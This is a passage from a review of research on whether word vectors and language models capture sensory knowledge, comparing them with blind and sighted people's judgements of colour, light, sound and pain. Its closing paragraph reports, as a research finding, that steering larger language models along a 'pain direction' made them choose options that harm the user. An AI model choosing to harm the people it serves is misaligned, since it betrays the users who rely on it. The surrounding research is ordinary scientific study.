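Blind people therefore agreed with sighted people about these verbs as closely as two groups of sighted people agreed with each other. Blind and sighted people both separated brief looks, such as peeking, from long ones, such as staring. They also arranged the light verbs by brightness (*blaze* against *glow*) and by steadiness (*glow* against *flash*).

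Lewis and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between blind and sighted people's judgements of verbs such as *twinkle*, *flare* and *sparkle*. Word-vector similarities correlated with sighted people's judgements at 0.59 and with blind people's at 0.63. The vectors therefore account for about 35 and 40 per cent of the variation in rank, whereas each group's judgements account for 81 per cent of the variation in the other's. Much of what blind and sighted people agree on about light is missing from the vectors, or at least from the cosines between them. Some of the gap may come from words with two uses. Bedny and colleagues left *blink* out of part of their analysis because its usual meaning concerns eyelids. A static vector combines that meaning with the blinking of a light.

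Bedny and colleagues had already considered whether their blind participants might be reporting only which words other people use together. They thought it unlikely, because similarity ratings of this kind predict performance on other tasks, such as deciding whether a robin is a bird, and because blind people use and define such verbs sensibly. Blind and sighted people also use the same brain regions when they reason about sentences with verbs of seeing. This evidence counts against the view that blind people merely repeat word patterns, though word patterns may still have helped them learn the meanings.

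### Goldfish with feathers

In *Inference is key to learning appearance from language*, Kim, Elli and Bedny replied that the disagreement was about how people learn appearance from language, and that they had never meant to deny that people do. They argue that language mostly conveys what kinds of animals exist and how those kinds relate to appearance. Someone who hears that "florbs" are birds can infer that florbs have feathers and wings, even if nobody has described one.

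Kim and colleagues gave reasons for thinking that the vectors work differently from people. Blind and sighted people agreed more with each other on every feature than either group did with the vectors. The vectors agreed with people about shape but not about texture, although blind and sighted people agreed closely about both. The vectors also produced errors that no person made, such as assigning feathers to goldfish. Kim and colleagues suggested that the vectors did well on shape because shape follows from taxonomy. Some of the shape words that Lewis and colleagues used, including *fins*, *scales* and *wings*, nearly identify the group an animal belongs to.

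The goldfish error is weaker evidence than it seems. Lewis and colleagues chose each animal's covering by comparing cosines between nouns, and Grand and colleagues found that comparing a word with single words matches human ratings much less well than placing it on a line between opposites. The vector for *goldfish* could be nearer to *feathers* than to *scales* because *scales* also refers to music and weighing. A probe trained on a few labelled animals might well get goldfish right from the same vectors. Blind people have had something like those labels, since others have told them that birds have feathers and fish have scales.

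Static vectors can also support inferences about a thing from its kind. Gajbhiye and colleagues' program, which copied the label of the most similar thing, did something close to what Kim and colleagues describe. Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* that a model without explicit inference can still contain knowledge that people would reach by inferring, because it picks up statistical traces of that knowledge in text. But static vectors have no way to tell when the inference fails, whereas a person can learn that hippos are mammals with almost no hair and treat them as an exception.

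### White elephants

A second letter disputed Kim and colleagues' argument from colour. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, pointed out that people don't always mention a feature that is easy to describe. They counted how often colour words described each of the 30 animals in 750 million words of film and television subtitles, in phrases like "black crow" and sentences like "crows are black". For 23 of the animals, the most common colour word was not the animal's usual colour. Only a quarter of all the colour descriptions gave an animal its usual colour.

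This is the same reporting bias that makes *green banana* more common than *yellow banana* in books. It undermines the conclusion drawn from the colour results, because blind people who learned only from descriptions would also have done badly on colour if the descriptions were mostly misleading. Ostarek and colleagues added that inference from kind cannot be the full explanation. People have to learn the kinds somehow, probably from what others say, and they can infer only general features from a kind. Ostarek and colleagues think that learning from descriptions and learning by inference depend on each other too closely for either to come first.

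Kim, Elli and Bedny agreed with the counts but drew a different conclusion in *Language, but not co-occurrence statistics, is useful for learning animal appearance*. Many of the odd colours came from names and idioms, such as the Red Lion Hotel and the Pink Panther, and one came from the belief that hippos make pink milk. When blind participants named the colours of their piles, they were more likely to give an animal its usual colour than the most common wrong one, so blind people are not simply repeating the colours that occur most often with each animal. They presumably understand that "crows are black" describes crows in general and that "this crow is white" describes an exception.

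Static vectors cannot make that distinction. According to Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, smaller language models, unlike blind people, also appear to be misled by raw frequency into calling bananas green.

Ostarek and colleagues counted words rather than testing vectors, so their result doesn't show how badly a vector would do on animal colours. PMI would reduce the error, as it would for bananas, and neighbours such as *snow* might help with polar bears. But the vectors also did poorly on colour in Lewis and colleagues' test, and they did not predict sighted people's colour sorting at all.

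### Which results separate the explanations

The colour results that started the argument fit both explanations, because Ostarek and colleagues have shown that sighted people rarely mention an animal's usual colour. Blind people's mistakes are more informative. If they relied only on remembered descriptions, there would be no reason for their errors to follow categories, and some would be expected to repeat common phrases, such as white elephants. If they infer an animal's appearance from its kind, they should give fur to mammals that have none, as many did with hippos. They might also have remembered the descriptions they had heard and guessed from the category when they had heard none. Kim and colleagues' experiments cannot distinguish this mixture from a general preference for inference.

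Blind people can learn some facts only from statements. Most agree that school buses are yellow, for example, though nothing about being a bus implies it. Hauptman and colleagues cite this result from a later study by Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and two colleagues, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021). Such facts spread unevenly through language. In the same line of work, all sighted participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, but only half of blind participants did.

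In the 2021 study, blind and sighted people judged whether two objects of the same kind were likely to be the same colour, which a person can work out without knowing what the colour is. Both groups agreed that two bananas probably match and, according to the National Eye Institute (2021), understood why. Two strawberries or two stop signs are more likely to match than two cars, because colour matters to the purpose of a stop sign but not to that of a car. Blind people also extended this reasoning to new objects, according to Barratt, who summarised the study for the British Psychological Society. New objects are a better test than familiar ones because nobody can have memorised a description of them.

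A static vector describes bananas in general and holds no separate information about two particular bananas, so it has no direct way to compare their colours. One could train a probe to predict how much a category's colour varies, and the vector might contain useful clues, since people often mention the colours of things that come in many colours. The probe would rely on how people talk about cars and bananas, while the blind participants could explain their answers by what colour is for.

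### How colourful a fairy tale book is

Hauptman and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning on objects that people make. They asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in 30 pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and mild painkillers. In each pair, many colours would help one object serve its purpose, for example by entertaining children or marking flavours, but would be irrelevant or distracting on the other.

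Both groups gave more colours to objects that benefit from being colourful, by about the same amount. On average, a blind person's estimates correlated at 0.59 with the sighted group's, while a sighted person's correlated at 0.72 with those of other sighted people. One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are usually for children, and that colours catch children's attention. A sighted participant said that the fairy tale books at home were colourful.

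Hauptman and colleagues conclude that blind people reason from what the maker intended. Their strongest evidence is a correlation of 0.82 between blind people's estimates and separate ratings of how much having many colours helps each object's function. But the raters were sighted and may have judged usefulness partly by remembering which objects are colourful. Blind people could also reach the right answer by loosely associating children's things with bright colours, the sort of link that static vectors encode well. The participants gave their reasons only after making their estimates, so the reasons may not describe how they reached those estimates.

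The researchers also gave the task to a version of the language model GPT-4 trained only on text. Its estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of a typical person in either group. For the difference within each pair alone, which removes the effect of shape, GPT-4's answers correlated with blind people's (0.60) but not significantly with sighted people's (0.23). Blind and sighted people's differences correlated at 0.51. GPT-4's answers therefore partly resembled those of people who had learned about colour from language, although some were unlike anyone's, such as its very high estimate for scrapbooking tape. Hauptman and colleagues did not test static vectors, so their study does not show whether a model that only counts neighbouring words could do the same.

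### Which senses a word involves

Blind people also know which senses go with which words, the kind of knowledge that word vectors encode best. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Speed, Poort and colleagues asked 17 people who had been blind from birth or early childhood and 17 sighted people to rate how strongly people experience the things named by 100 Dutch nouns through each of six senses, on the Lancaster norms' 0 to 5 scale. They asked about "people" instead of "you" to find out what blind people know about how others experience things.

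The two groups did not differ reliably in their overall ratings for sight. The correlations between their average ratings for the 100 nouns were:

| Smell | Touch | Hearing | Taste | Inside the body | Sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

Blind and sighted people's ratings correlate least for sight, and ratings for some words differ widely although the two groups' averages are equal. Blind people rated perfume 2.1 for sight and sighted people 3.5, perhaps because blind people have little experience of the bottles. Blind people rated kerosene 2.5 and sighted people 0.8. But the correlation would be lower for sight than for smell even if blind people knew as much about both, because most of the nouns had high sight ratings, and small disagreements lower a correlation more when ratings are close together.

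Blind people rated touch higher than sighted people did for every group of nouns except animals, most of which people rarely get to touch. Their own experience seems to have influenced their answers, even though the question was about people in general. Static vectors are trained on text written mostly by sighted people, so where the two groups differ, the vectors should be closer to the sighted ratings.

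Gestures measure knowledge without relying on words, so they can show some differences between blind and sighted people that a comparison based only on words would miss. Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025), in *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, asked 30 blind and 30 sighted Turkish speakers to act out the meanings of words without speaking, and then to list the features of the same things. Blind people made fewer gestures than sighted people for animals and for large objects such as bridges, but not for things people handle, such as spoons. They were also less likely to trace a thing's outline in the air. The two groups' feature lists had much in common and differed in details, mainly for animals.

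Blind and sighted people also broadly agree on how colours relate to other qualities, but agree less on the details. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that early-blind people also judge red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. Carter and colleagues describe evidence from brain recordings that both groups have knowledge of colour derived from language, and that sighted people also have a form derived from seeing.

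### Whether blind people rely more on word patterns

If blind people learn more from language, word statistics might predict their behaviour better than that of sighted people. Anceresi and colleagues tested this by reanalysing an experiment in which 21 early-blind and 21 sighted Italian speakers listened to 120 adjectives and 120 invented words, and decided as fast as they could whether each was real. For each adjective, the researchers averaged the cosines between its fastText vector and those of its five nearest neighbours. People generally recognise a word faster when it has close neighbours.

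Both groups showed this effect, and it was stronger in blind people. When the average cosine was 0.1 higher, blind people responded about 3.6 per cent faster and sighted people about 2.5 per cent faster. The difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.047), and p fell to 0.025 after the researchers removed outliers.

The experiment measured reaction times and did not ask anyone what a word means. It supports the idea that blind people are more sensitive to how words are distributed, but it doesn't show that they use those distributions to work out what things look like. It also doesn't show that the vectors encode anything sensory, because the density of a word's neighbourhood would have the same effect for words with no sensory meaning.

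### When a model agrees with blind people

Agreement between word vectors and people born blind is good evidence that some information about appearance can be recovered from text alone. The evidence is especially clear for colour and light, because touch and hearing are no substitute for seeing them. Blind people can, however, also learn about shape and texture by touch. Locke argued that a blind person could learn a statue's shape from a description, but not its colour, because touch had already taught that person what shapes are. Word vectors have no such earlier experience, so blind people's success with shape does not show that text alone would be enough.

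Closer agreement with blind people than with sighted people can also be a bad sign. In Lewis and colleagues' test, the vectors predicted blind people's colour sorting but not sighted people's, and blind people's sorting was often wrong, so the vectors reproduced a partly mistaken idea of animal colours. Kim and colleagues suggest that this happened because blind people's colour piles partly followed taxonomy, which is what vectors encode best. On this account, blind people and the vectors both had little information about the actual colours but good information about which animals are alike. Within-category controls like Barenholtz's could test this by checking whether the vectors still predict people's answers among mammals alone.

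Even when word vectors and blind people give the same answers, they may reach them in different ways. Blind people can ask questions, notice that somebody is joking, and work out what a speaker must have seen. In an example from Bedny and colleagues, a listener who hears someone complain of being stared at throughout lunch can infer that staring can go on for some time. The same sentence contributes to a static vector only the fact that *stared* appeared near *lunch*.

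In Bedny and colleagues' study, blind people agreed with one another more closely than sighted people did on verbs of touching and of making sounds. The researchers doubt that sharper hearing or touch is the reason and suspect that blind people talk about sounds and textures more often. They propose checking this by counting such verbs in what blind people say and write. Training vectors on the same material would show whether any such difference is large enough to change what the vectors encode.

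## What pictures, sounds and larger text models add

Researchers can look for what word vectors lack by comparing them with blind people's answers, or by giving a program photographs, recordings or far more text and seeing which scores improve. If text vectors agree better with people after a researcher adds recordings of violins and cellos, the vectors alone probably lacked information about how the instruments sound.

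### Joining a recording to a word vector

*Multimodal Distributional Semantics* (2014), by Elia Bruni, Nam-Khanh Tran and Marco Baroni, is a well-known early example of adding pictures to text. The method finds small patches in each picture, sorts similar patches into groups called "visual words", and counts the patches in each group. This gives each picture a row of counts, much like a word's row of neighbour counts. *Visual and Affective Multimodal Models of Word Meaning in Language and Mind* (2021), by De Deyne, Navarro and colleagues, describes the improvements such models had made over text alone as fairly modest.

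Kiela and Clark (2015), in *Multi- and Cross-Modal Semantics Beyond Vision*, did the same with sound. For each word they downloaded up to 50 recordings, each at most a minute long, from Freesound, a website where people upload and tag sounds. They cut each recording into short frames and described each frame by its mix of frequencies, on a scale that approximates human hearing. They then sorted the frames into 300 groups, counted the frames in each group, and averaged the counts over a word's recordings. For the text half, they trained 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors on 8 billion words of Wikipedia and news.

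The simplest way to join the two is to put one list after the other. Let $a$ be a word's text vector and $b$ its sound vector, both scaled to length 1, and let $\alpha$ be the weight on text. The joint vector is $\alpha a$ followed by $(1-\alpha)b$, and the cosine similarity of two words works out to

$$\cos_{\text{joint}}=\frac{\alpha^2\cos_{\text{text}}+(1-\alpha)^2\cos_{\text{sound}}}{\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2}$$

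The joint similarity is therefore a weighted average of the other two. With $\alpha=0.5$ it is the plain average, so two words with a text similarity of 0.3 and a sound similarity of 0.7 get 0.5. Kiela and Clark fixed $\alpha$ at 0.5 for their main results, so they did not adjust it to fit the test.

They compared the similarities with human scores from two collections of word pairs. MEN asks how related two words are, while SimLex-999 asks how similar they are and tells people to ignore mere association. Two graduate students also marked the pairs in which both things have a distinctive sound, such as *guitar* and *piano*. The scores are Spearman correlations with the human ratings:

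| Word pairs | Number of pairs | Text only | Sound only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEN, all pairs with recordings | 2,590 | 0.687 | 0.325 | 0.680 |
| MEN, both things have a distinctive sound | 233 | 0.603 | 0.510 | 0.662 |
| SimLex-999, all pairs with recordings | 534 | 0.320 | 0.161 | 0.314 |
| SimLex-999, both things have a distinctive sound | 216 | 0.314 | 0.201 | 0.345 |

Adding sound improved the score only on the word pairs for which sound should matter, and slightly lowered it on the full sets. This comparison is a useful control, because a second source that merely smoothed out errors in the text vectors would have raised the scores on the full sets too. The gain on the MEN pairs is fairly convincing, but the gain on SimLex-999 is only 0.03 on 216 pairs, and Kiela and Clark give no significance tests.

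The control does not show that the gain comes from the sounds themselves. Freesound's users choose the tags, and a recording tagged with both *breakfast* and *dinner* would count towards both words. The sound vectors put *dinner*, *meal*, *lunch* and *breakfast* close together, although probably nobody could tell recordings of these from other clattering plates by ear. Some of the information may therefore come from how people label sounds.

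Kiela and Clark's test on musical instruments has the same weakness, but its results fit their suggestion that writers rarely describe in detail how an instrument sounds. They had a program sort 52 instruments into five groups, then compared the groups with the usual classes, such as brass and woodwind. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match was 0.39 with sound alone, 0.47 with text alone and 0.54 with both.

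They also tried adding sound during training by making skip-gram predict a word's sound features along with its neighbours. This version scored 0.602 on the sound-relevant MEN pairs, the same as text alone. They think its vectors still depended too much on text. In *Learning Neural Audio Embeddings for Grounding Semantics in Auditory Perception*, Kiela and Clark report that sound features from neural networks work better than the counts they used in 2015.

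### From a sound to its name

One of Kiela and Clark's experiments comes close to testing recognition, the strongest of the four claims about word vectors. They trained a program to convert sound vectors into text vectors, leaving out one word each time. They then gave it the missing word's sound vector and ranked all the words by how close their text vectors were to the program's output. Its training included no example linking that sound to its name, so it could succeed only if the arrangement of the sounds resembled the arrangement of the words.

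| | Right word first | In the top 5 | In the top 20 | In the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound to word | 0.8% | 6.5% | 17.5% | 31.3% |
| Word to sound | 0.7% | 6.7% | 22.2% | 37.3% |
| Guessing | 0.0% | 0.9% | 4.0% | 8.5% |

The two arrangements share some structure, since the right word was in the top 20 about four times as often as expected by chance. But the program almost never named the sound. Kiela and Clark quote an earlier study that did the same with pictures and ranked the right answer first 2.4 per cent of the time. These tests also use averages over many recordings or pictures, which is easier than naming one sound. A program can do far better with training examples for the sound, but then the examples link the sound to its word, and the word vectors are not needed for that.

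### Which judgements improve with pictures

Text vectors easily capture that an apple is more like a pear than a hammer. De Deyne and colleagues tested pictures on harder comparisons, where knowing the category doesn't help. They gave 40 people sets of three things from one category, such as *falcon*, *flamingo* and *penguin*, and asked which two were most related in meaning.

The text vectors came from Word2Vec, trained on 2.16 billion words of subtitles, fiction, web pages and simple encyclopedia articles. The picture vectors came from a neural network trained to label photographs, and each was an average over at least 50 photographs of one thing. For comparison, the researchers also built vectors from *word associations*, the first words that come to mind when people are given a word. Nearly 89,000 people had each given three responses to 14 to 18 words. Responses to *miracle*, for example,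 might include *magic*, *religion* and *Jesus*.

They repeated the comparison on five collections of similarity ratings, two of them by Carina Silberer and Mirella Lapata, who had people rate the same kinds of noun pair once for meaning and once for appearance. The scores are correlations with people's judgements:

| Judgements | Text | Text and pictures | Word associations | Word associations and pictures |
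|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three things from one category | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| MEN | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| MTURK-771, various relations | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Silberer and Lapata, meaning | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Silberer and Lapata, appearance | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

Adding picture vectors to text vectors helped most on judgements of how alike two things look, and least on MEN and MTURK-771, whose pairs are often related by topic. On the appearance judgements, picture vectors alone scored 0.74, and adding text raised the score by only about 0.01. Text vectors seem to contain little information about visual similarity that pictures lack.

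Across the five collections, adding pictures raised the average score by 0.08 for text vectors and 0.02 for word-association vectors. De Deyne and colleagues conclude that people already draw on what they have seen when they produce associations, so pictures add less. But part of the difference arises simply because association vectors usually start with a higher score and have less room to improve. On MEN, where both start at 0.79, the gains are almost the same (0.03 for text and 0.02 for associations).

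The gains are also slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the weight on pictures that gave the best score on the test itself. Since that weight could be zero, adding pictures could never lower a score. This inflation should be small for the thousands of pairs in Silberer and Lapata's collection, but larger for the 300 pairs from SimLex-999.

There is some evidence that the gain comes from what the pictures show. The researchers also tried adding nine human ratings of each word's emotional tone. On the sets of concrete things, the ratings raised the correlation for text by only 0.04, compared with 0.12 for pictures. On sets of abstract words, for which the researchers had no pictures, the ratings raised it from 0.62 to 0.74. Different information therefore helped with different words, as one would expect if the content mattered.

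The picture vectors, however, reflect more than appearance. The network learned from photographs that people had sorted under nouns, so its features are suited to telling kinds of thing apart. Comparing things within one category reduces this effect but does not remove it, because a network trained to separate penguins from falcons has also learned finer categories.

Simpler image data can avoid the problem. In *comp-syn*, Srinivasa Desikan, Hull and colleagues (2020) used only the range of colours in the first 100 Google Images results for each of 40,000 words, without identifying any objects. They represented each word with 8 to 16 numbers. Pairs of words with similar colours also tended to have similar Word2Vec vectors. The colours were better than Word2Vec at predicting how concrete a pair of words is, with an R² of 0.96 against 0.17, but these figures are for straight-line fits, apparently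 to averages over large groups of pairs. A curve fitted to Word2Vec similarities explained over 99 per cent of the variation. The colours therefore have a simpler relation to concreteness, but this is weaker evidence that Word2Vec lacks the information than the gap in R² suggests. Word2Vec was slightly better at telling metaphors from literal phrases, at 95 per cent against 92.

According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, most work linking language models to the senses has used still pictures or video, and the field has neglected taste and smell. Kiela and Clark mention a 2015 experiment on smell that they ran with Luana Bulat. Neither they nor De Deyne and colleagues added any measurement of touch, so their results don't show how much data on textures and temperatures would improve on text.

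### More text

De Deyne and colleagues also replaced their Word2Vec vectors with the two downloadable sets of GloVe vectors. Adding pictures raised the correlation by 0.13 for the GloVe vectors trained on 6 billion words, but by only 0.06 for those trained on 840 billion. The larger corpus therefore supplied some of the information that pictures had added, and De Deyne and colleagues suggest that descriptions of how things look are scarce in all but the largest collections of text. The larger corpus consists of web pages and the smaller one of news and Wikipedia, so the kind of text may matter too.

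Larger language models train on far more text than Word2Vec and GloVe and also use word order. Their first layer still has static vectors, one for each word or fragment of a word. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) sorted the 50,265 static vectors of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, into 200 groups. One group centred on *smell*, *scent* and *aroma*, another on music, and two mixed colours with flavours, such as *purple* and *orange* with *chocolate* and *tomato*. They identified these themes by eye, but the smell group clearly shows that the static vectors associate words related to the same sense before the model processes any sentence.

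Researchers can also give chat models the same surveys as people. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales. Eleven were the Lancaster scales for six senses and five parts of the body. The other seven came from the Glasgow norms and included how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word is. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were also trained on images.

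Xu and colleagues first measured how well individual people agree with one another on each scale, and then how well each model agrees with individual people. They counted the cases with no sign that the model agreed less well than another person would:

| Scales | Models and scales compared | No worse than another person | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not about a particular sense | 28 | 16 | 7 of 7 |
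| Senses | 24 | 4 | 4 of 6 |
| Movements of the body | 20 | 2 | 2 of 5 |

Xu and colleagues conclude from the clear pattern across the three kinds of scale that language alone recovers little of what people know through their senses and bodies. The groups are less distinct than their labels suggest, because the first includes the size of things and how easy they are to picture, both of which have a good deal to do with sight. The table also doesn't show how much the models differ. GPT-4 accounts for all six successes on the sensory and movement scales.

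### What training on images explains

Training on images might explain GPT-4's lead. Xu and colleagues tested this by calculating how closely people's ratings on each scale follow their ratings for sight. Concreteness ratings follow sight ratings closely, but taste ratings hardly do. GPT-4 improved more on GPT-3.5 for scales that follow sight more closely. This relation accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in improvement between scales, and for 26 per cent when Gemini was compared with PaLM.

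GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways, however, and by outside estimates it is about ten times as large. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, tried to make a closer comparison by adding GPT-4o, which handles sound and video as well as images and which they assume to be about the size of GPT-4. They asked each model to rate 3,611 Lancaster words ten times, using the instructions that people had received. These are the Spearman correlations with people's average ratings:

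| Sense | GPT-3.5 (text only) | GPT-4 (text and images) | GPT-4o (text, images, sound and video) | Two groups of ten people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Touch | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Sight | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Inside the body | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Smell | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Taste | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

GPT-4o did much worse than GPT-4 on sight and no better on hearing. If training on more kinds of input were the cause, it should have done at least as well on both. Lee and colleagues conclude that the added inputs brought no clear improvement in this respect.

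The last column, which gives the correlation between the average ratings of two groups of ten people, makes GPT-4 look closer to perfect than it is. GPT-4's score is its correlation with the average of about twenty people, which is less noisy than an average of ten. By the standard correction for this difference, a program that knew the true ratings would score about 0.91 for sight and 0.80 for taste. GPT-4 predicts the ratings about as well as the average of ten people would, or a little worse, and falls well short of the maximum.

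GPT-3.5's touch ratings have a correlation of −0.10 with people's, the strangest result in the table. This can't be because text lacks the information, since Word2Vec vectors predict touch ratings better than chance and GPT-3.5 trained on far more text. GPT-3.5 gave the words an average touch rating of 3.97 out of 5, compared with 1.21 from people, so it seems to have misinterpreted the question or the scale.

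A probe on word vectors learns from thousands of human ratings before it makes a prediction, while a chat model has only the instructions. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) shows how much those examples matter. The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, on 1,572 English words, and its correlations with people's ratings ranged from −0.08 for sight to 0.51 for actions with the hand. They then *fine-tuned* it, continuing its training on human ratings of 2,358 words. Its correlations on the test words rose above 0.8 for seven of the eleven scales, including touch, which rose from 0.32 to 0.83.

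Fine-tuning on ratings can teach a model how people use a scale, but not 1,572 facts about other words. Most of the relevant information must have been in the model already, or in the way it relates new words to the ones in the examples. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings also helped with English words, though less than fine-tuning on English ratings. Training on questions and answers about the senses helped much less, and did not improve the scores for hearing and smell.

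Taste improved least, from 0.36 to 0.56. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the human ratings, most of which are close to zero, as they are in the Mandarin norms. Their results also show that a score from direct questions depends heavily on the words and procedure used. For sight, Lee and colleagues got a correlation of 0.33 from GPT-4o-mini, while Wu and colleagues got −0.08.

Both studies test only sense association, the weakest claim. The ratings are also public, so some may have been in the models' training data. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and far more capable ones have replaced them, so the low scores don't show the limits of what language models can do.

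### Tones, colours and flavours

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked the more demanding question of how similar two particular sights, sounds or tastes are. Four of their six modalities are heard (pitch, loudness, consonants and the timbre of instruments), and the other two are colour and taste. Unlike the six Lancaster senses, they do not include touch.

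The models could not hear or see, so the researchers described each item in writing. They gave colours, for instance, as the codes web designers use. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples, and the model rated other pairs from 0 to 1, ten times each. Correlations with people's judgements were highest for pitch (0.92 with GPT-4), loudness (0.89 with GPT-3.5) and colour (0.89 with GPT-4). They were lower for consonants (0.57 with GPT-4), taste (0.54 with GPT-3.5) and timbre (0.42 with GPT-3.5). On pitch and consonants, GPT-4 agreed with people about as closely as two groups of people agreed with each other.

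The order of these results may depend as much on how the stimuli were described as on the senses themselves. Pitch, loudness and colour can all be described with numbers, and a program can do fairly well just by comparing those numbers. The eight tones in the loudness test ran from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels, and people confuse tones that are close in loudness. If the model received the decibel values, it needed to know almost nothing about sound. The models did worst on instruments and flavours, which have only names, such as *violin* and *quinine*. Those tests are also the closest to what could be tried with static vectors.

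To test pitch, the researchers used 25 tones covering two octaves. The models rated tones exactly one octave apart as more alike than tones slightly closer together, as Western listeners do. Comparing frequencies alone would not produce this pattern. The models could have learned it from books about music, since GPT-4 mentioned octaves when the researchers asked it to explain its ratings. The order of Bach's chords similarly reflects the circle of fifths, even though it contains no sound.

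Marjieh and colleagues also compared GPT-4, which was trained on images, with the text-only models GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 across the six tests. GPT-4 beat their average by 0.15 for colour, but by about as much for pitch (0.16), taste (0.16) and consonants (0.14). Pictures cannot explain an improvement in pitch, so the researchers suspect that GPT-4 benefited mostly from richer training on text. Together with the results for GPT-4o, this makes Xu and colleagues' explanation doubtful. A firm answer would need two models that differ only in whether they trained on images, but these studies used commercial models whose makers disclose few details.

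### Pain sentences without a language model

Researchers have also used probes to argue that language models represent places, times and feelings. Barenholtz repeated some of these studies with static vectors instead of a language model. Of these, the test of pain is the most closely related to the senses.

The 200 sentences in that test come from *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026), a study of 25 openly available language models. Half are about pain and half are controls. Each sets a scene, such as a knife cutting a finger, and ends with "I feel:". Tagliabue and colleagues averaged a model's internal activity over the pain sentences and subtracted the average over the controls. This gives a direction, much as subtracting *small* from *large* does in semantic projection. Each sentence is scored by how far it lies in that direction.

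They summarise the scores with the *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen pain sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. If two pain sentences score 5 and 2 and three controls score 4, 1 and 0, the pain sentence scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUC is 0.83.

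Barenholtz calculated the direction from averaged static vectors instead. These are the results for sentences left out of that calculation:

| Method | AUC, main set | AUC, second set with more uniform wording |
|---|---|---|
| Best count of surface features such as keywords | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| GloVe | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Word2Vec | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| fastText | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 25 language models | 0.91 to 1.00 | 0.85 to 0.94 |

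An independent review of *The Pain Axis* tried the keyword counts and concluded that the separation does not come from vocabulary. That conclusion was premature, since static vectors close about half the gap between the counts and the language models. Vectors can pick up a sentence about pain even when it contains no word on the keyword list, because words like *knife* and *slices* occur near many of the same words as *pain*.

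Static vectors are therefore the baseline for language models. They reach an AUC of 0.88 on these sentences, so the same score from a language model is no evidence that it has learned anything more. A higher score is necessary for a stronger claim but not sufficient. A language model trains on more text and can adjust a word's meaning to its sentence, so it may simply have better word associations.

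Barenholtz also re-examined the claim that pain is distinct from fear. The controls subtracted to find the direction for pain include fear sentences, which pushes that direction away from fear, and its cosine with the direction for fear is only 0.12. In a second version of their paper, Tagliabue and colleagues compared pain only with neutral sentences, and the cosine rose to 0.58. The cosine between pain and other negative emotion rose from 0.21 to 0.77. Static vectors show the same pattern. A small difference between pain and fear remains in both the larger text models and the static vectors, so word co-occurrence can produce it too.

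Only 20 of the 100 sentences describe physical pain. The rest concern social rejection, moral injury and other kinds of distress. When Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain direction to a model's activity, the model wrote more about worthlessness and moral failure than about the body. The test therefore provides more evidence about the language of suffering than about what a burn feels like.

### Where language models stay ahead

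Language models clearly did better on some of these tests. The pain direction in static vectors barely separated pain from intense pleasant experiences, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71, while all 25 language models separated the two. Words for strong feeling probably occur in both kinds of sentence, so averaging the word vectors may not be enough to tell them apart. Static vectors did at least as well as the language models on sentences that describe an injury as painless, though the wording of such sentences may make them easy to identify.

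Part of the larger text models' advantage in locating places comes from knowing which place a name refers to. In Barenholtz's tests, averaged word vectors predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, while the language model Llama-2, with 7 billion parameters, reached 0.88. Static vectors that represented whole Wikipedia articles instead of words, so that each vector stood for a single place, closed most of that gap, with an R² of 0.79.

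This probably applies to sensory words too. Some of what larger models add about the senses may just be the ability to tell one use of *sharp* or *bright* from another. Llama-2 was still more precise than the article vectors, with a typical error of about 760 kilometres compared with 2,450, and it was somewhat better at ordering places within a country.

Some tests can't be run on static word vectors, because the vectors don't make choices. Adding the pain direction to the activity of language models made the larger ones choose options that harm the user, which they almost never did otherwise. Random directions of the same size had much less effect. Barenholtz's comparison doesn't bear on this result, which concerns what a model does with a representation, whereas a probe shows only that the information is there.

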